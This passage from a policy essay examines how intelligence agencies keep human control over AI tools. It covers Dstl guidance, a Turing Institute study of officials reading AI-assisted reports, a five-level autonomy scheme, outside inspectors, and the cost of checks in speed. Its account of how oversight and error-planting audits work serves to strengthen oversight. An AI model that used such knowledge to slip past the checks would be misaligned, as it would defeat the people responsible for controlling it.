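8. Try it with real users and messy problems, not just in a laboratory.

The second principle is the most useful against embedded bias. Dstl gives the example of crime statistics, which depend partly on whether an officer records an offence or gives a verbal warning. An officer who prevents a crime may produce no data. The guidance also tells agencies to ask about their software suppliers' political views and other interests.

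Dstl is right that experiments can't easily show whether AI improves a judgement about a country's policy in ten years' time. Planted errors avoid part of the problem, because the tester knows the answer, but they test only part of the job. Dstl prefers to ask users about their experience, but people can feel in control when they aren't. Dstl also notes in its guidance that analysts may get bored if the technology is too helpful, and then report their experience inaccurately. Interviews are better at finding practical problems, such as analysts feeling that they are "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

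Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied the next person in the chain, the official who reads the report. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, commissioned the study. The researchers spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier.

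The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they would normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause, and wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. Those who knew more about the technology dominated the discussion. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials knew researchers were watching, so they may have been more cautious than usual.

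Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. The report should make sense to any reader, with details of the system's performance available on request. Before writing it, analysts would reduce the model's error statistics to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and then to one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help them choose among the standard probability terms that British assessments already use.

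A single rating would spare ministers a page of statistics, but it can hide that a program works well in deserts and badly in forests. The analyst would need a rating for the kind of case at hand. The confirmation that officials want can also mislead them. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when they saw that its assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed, although this agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. An official could likewise put more trust in two reports because they agree, even though both rely on one database.

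The study does not settle when readers need to know that analysts used AI. Most participants thought a final product usually need only state that its authors had used AI, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the model's limits. That is reasonable if the analyst can judge those limits. The researchers also wanted a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, with each organisation checking whether a system suits a particular problem. At the time, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI it used.

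The American proposal concerns how much involvement to require. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, argue that people lose influence gradually as software takes over more of the ranking, filtering and framing. They define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override outputs, either at the moment of decision or earlier through the system's design. They then set out five levels of autonomy:

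| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and makes predictions | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within a defined mission | Build in ethical limits and clear accountability |
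| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex settings | Test it before use and limit it through institutions and doctrine |

A program that ranks intercepts and drafts a warning would be at level 2. The table places the first risk to judgement at this fairly low level, where the system's framing can influence analysts before they deliberate.

Annett and Giordano call their overall model Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It would require human approval at set thresholds of escalation, understandable outputs, and auditable decision logs. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. The essay reports no trial of the model, and SYNTHComm's duties are hard to verify as written. An agency that ordered analysts to question a model's assumptions might not learn whether they did unless it also measured something like a catch rate.

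### What outside inspectors can check

Agencies would run most of these tests on themselves, as they do with the audits that Directive 505 requires. An agency that has spent heavily on a system has some reason not to search thoroughly for its faults, so outside inspection matters.

New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, has reviewed how the country's two intelligence agencies use AI or plan to use it. The review had two parts, according to *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026). The first was a research report on the rules for AI, its possible uses in intelligence and the difficulties of overseeing it. The second looked at the agencies' own use, and a public summary of that part appeared in June 2026.

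Canada's review body announced a similar inquiry in October 2025. According to CJME, it covers how security agencies define, use and oversee AI, which they have used for tasks ranging from translating documents to detecting malware. The aim is to identify "potential gaps or risks". Inspectors could answer much of this from policies and interviews, but to find out whether analysts catch errors, they would need to run tests or see results from the agencies' own tests.

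Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees surveillance, has approached AI through the law on intrusion. IPCO (2025) describes a framework for deciding whether a model is a suitable and justified way to achieve an operational aim. The framework supports the legal test of proportionality but does not replace it. A model could pass because it intrudes little on people's privacy, even if the analysts who use it never question its results.

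Secrecy limits the public more than it limits these inspectors. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the Canadian body has a legal right to full and timely access to information held by the departments it reviews. Readers outside government depend on what NSIRA can publish. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of the errors analysts miss would help an adversary. An inspector could still reveal whether an agency had tested its analysts, how many cases the test used, and whether the results met a standard set in advance.

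Expertise is scarce too. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether the Technical Advisory Panel, six people who advise the British commissioner on technology, can match the expertise of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The CIA alone ran more than 300 AI projects in a year. If a panel of six had to review that many, each member would have more than 50.

When an agency depends on an outside supplier, security clearances alone don't give inspectors the access they need. Their right to see what a department holds may not extend to a company's information, such as a model's full training data or the reasons for its latest update. Agencies could write inspectors' access into their contracts, but a large supplier may refuse. The supplier can also change the model after an inspection. Even an unchanged model can get worse as the world changes, and Hughes and colleagues cite research that found such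 decline in 91% of cases.

Inspectors can get around part of this problem by planting errors, reading discarded reports and tracking objections. These tests require access to the agency's system and staff, but not to the inside of the model. They would show which mistakes get past the analysts, even if nobody could explain why the model made them. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

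### Whether the checks cost too much speed

Real human control takes time, and adversaries may not bother with it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a human review step can be both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage" when the other side lets its machines act alone. The article limits this claim to decisions in which the relative speed of attack and defence is becoming decisive. Few intelligence assessments are of that kind, but a warning of an incoming attack might be.

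The concern also applies to slower work. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI saved. Annett and Giordano describe the same problem and warn that agencies in a hurry will be tempted to skip continued testing, and that mistakes can then reinforce one another. Dstl replies that speed is only part of the advantage intelligence provides, and that time spent working out how an AI reached its answer can lead to a better decision.

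Much of this work can also be done without delaying current reports, such as reading discarded reports or following last year's objections. Altering one draft in 40 takes up about 2.5% of an analyst's reviewing time. Independent first judgements and a second analyst for disagreements take more time, and an agency could reserve them for its most serious conclusions. A daily count of aircraft might need only a weekly audit, while an assessment that could start a war would justify several hours of reading by someone who had not seen the machine's draft.

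Annett and Giordano recommend this kind of scaling, with more human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy where time is short. Their rule gives no clear answer when the risk is high and time is also short, as on the first day of the campaign against Iran. Agencies would have to decide in advance which checks nobody may skip, because commanders under pressure will usually find a reason to skip a check.

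The stakes can also rise after an entry has been checked. When someone first labelled the site in Minab, the label was one of thousands of routine entries, and a brief review may have seemed enough. Years later, the label helped to select a target. An agency that scales its checks to the stakes therefore has to recheck an old entry whenever someone wants to use it for a more serious purpose.
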